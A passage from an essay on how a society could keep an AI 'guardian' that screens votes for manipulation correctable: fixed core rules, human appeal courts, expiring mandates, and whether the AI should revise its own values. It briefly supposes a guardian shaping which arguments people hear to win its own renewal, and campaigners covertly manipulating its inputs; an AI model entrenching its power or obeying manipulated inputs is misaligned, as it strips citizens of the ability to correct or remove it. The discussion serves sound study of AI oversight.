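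The founders could set a *fixed core* of rules that no vote can change, such as bans on threats and on lies about what is on the ballot. A vote to change the definition of manipulation would have to satisfy only the core. The guardian could usually check this without a theory of autonomy, and it couldn't use its current definition to block changes to that definition. But a patient campaigner could use companions first to get the definition narrowed and then to change the charter. Any mistake in the core would also be permanent, so the founders would have good reason to keep it very small.

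The society could instead give the final decision to a group of people, such as a court or an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. This ends the regress because nobody can appeal further, though the group can still be wrong. Its members may have grown up with companions too, and campaigners would have a strong motive to influence so few people. But the group could respond to practices that the founders never imagined, and later members could reverse its decisions.

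Bentham's Bulldog would like an early transfer of wider powers to AI to be reversible through a legal process, such as a constitutional convention, so that humans could take back control. In an interview with Forethought, he discusses whether people should keep that option or "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. People who can overrule a good guardian may do so just when a skilled campaign has misled them. But binding themselves makes sense only if they're confident they have chosen the right course, and Odysseus was tied up only until his ship had passed the Sirens.

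The founders could also make the guardian's mandate expire after, say, 20 years unless citizens renew it. Citizens could then remove the guardian without having to prove that it is mistaken. If they renewed a mistaken guardian's mandate 70 per cent of the time, independently each time, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. The real chance might be much higher, because deciding for decades which arguments people may hear could help the guardian win renewal. The guardian shouldn't certify its own renewal vote. Expiry also gives campaigners a date to wait for, since they might face no guardian after a failed renewal.

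Expiry seems the best protection against a permanent mistake, because the guardian loses its power if people do nothing. It doesn't help with individual cases before the mandate ends, so a society might combine it with human appeal, and apply the fixed core to the renewal vote. Somebody would still have to choose the mandate's length and the core's contents, but most of the guardian's later rulings wouldn't depend on getting those choices exactly right.

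### A guardian that changes its own mind

The corrections described so far come from outside the guardian, but a guardian might also correct itself. Bentham's Bulldog argues that society should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. He would first want strong evidence that they were aligned, good at philosophy and unwilling to lock in their current values. He would also want their preferences to be stable enough to change only for good reasons, and would want them to have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company.

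His main argument is that AI systems could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent and much quicker to decide. He also argues that nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't. He compares locking in our values to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. Without lock-in, though, he expects values to drift over long periods towards whichever ones spread most efficiently. He would prefer them to change through careful reflection.

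The argument about past mistakes also applies to theories of autonomy. Some opponents of women's suffrage claimed that wives would vote as their husbands told them. A guardian built in 1800 and never allowed to reconsider might have discarded every married woman's vote as the product of her husband's influence. A reflective guardian might have worked out that this was wrong, perhaps long before most citizens did.

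A guardian with fixed rules is easier to live under, however. Campaigners can plan around its rules, citizens can predict its rulings, and auditors can compare today's verdict with one from 30 years ago. If a reflective guardian changes its theory halfway through a campaign, people may lose votes for doing something that was acceptable when they did it. A guardian that reflects on autonomy may also form a view about how much independence matters. It might then discard votes for communal duty partly because it thinks communal duty is a mistake, a question the founders wanted citizens to decide.

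Citizens would also need to tell good reflection from bad. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that an AI might endorse something that isn't valuable. He answers that we can ask it, once we have some assurance that it's good at philosophy, and plans to explain in later essays how to get that assurance. In the interview with Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubts that having AI systems repeatedly evaluate themselves will work well enough. The two also discuss whether people could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than they are. If people accept only conclusions that don't seem strange to them, they may lock in something mediocre, because some of the best moral ideas probably seemed strange at first.

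A guardian that is open to argument is also open to manipulation. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Cohen-Sasson on Machine Manipulation*, 2026), the legal scholar Or Cohen-Sasson defines machine manipulation as covertly shaping a machine's inputs to redirect it from the task someone gave it. For example, instead of offering the lowest price, a seller might trick a buyer's AI assistant into choosing her shop. Campaigners could try to manipulate even a fixed guardian by disguising a forbidden practice. With a reflective guardian, they could also try to change its standard, and a single success might affect every later vote.

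One compromise would have the guardian apply a published standard that it couldn't change, while a separate AI adviser studied autonomy and proposed improvements to the standard. Citizens would vote on each proposal, and any change would apply only to later campaigns. This would keep the guardian predictable and still let people benefit from what the adviser learned, but a bad standard would stay in force until a majority saw what was wrong with it. The adviser would probably also argue far better than anyone opposing its proposals, so the society would need a way to tell whether it had persuaded voters or manipulated them.
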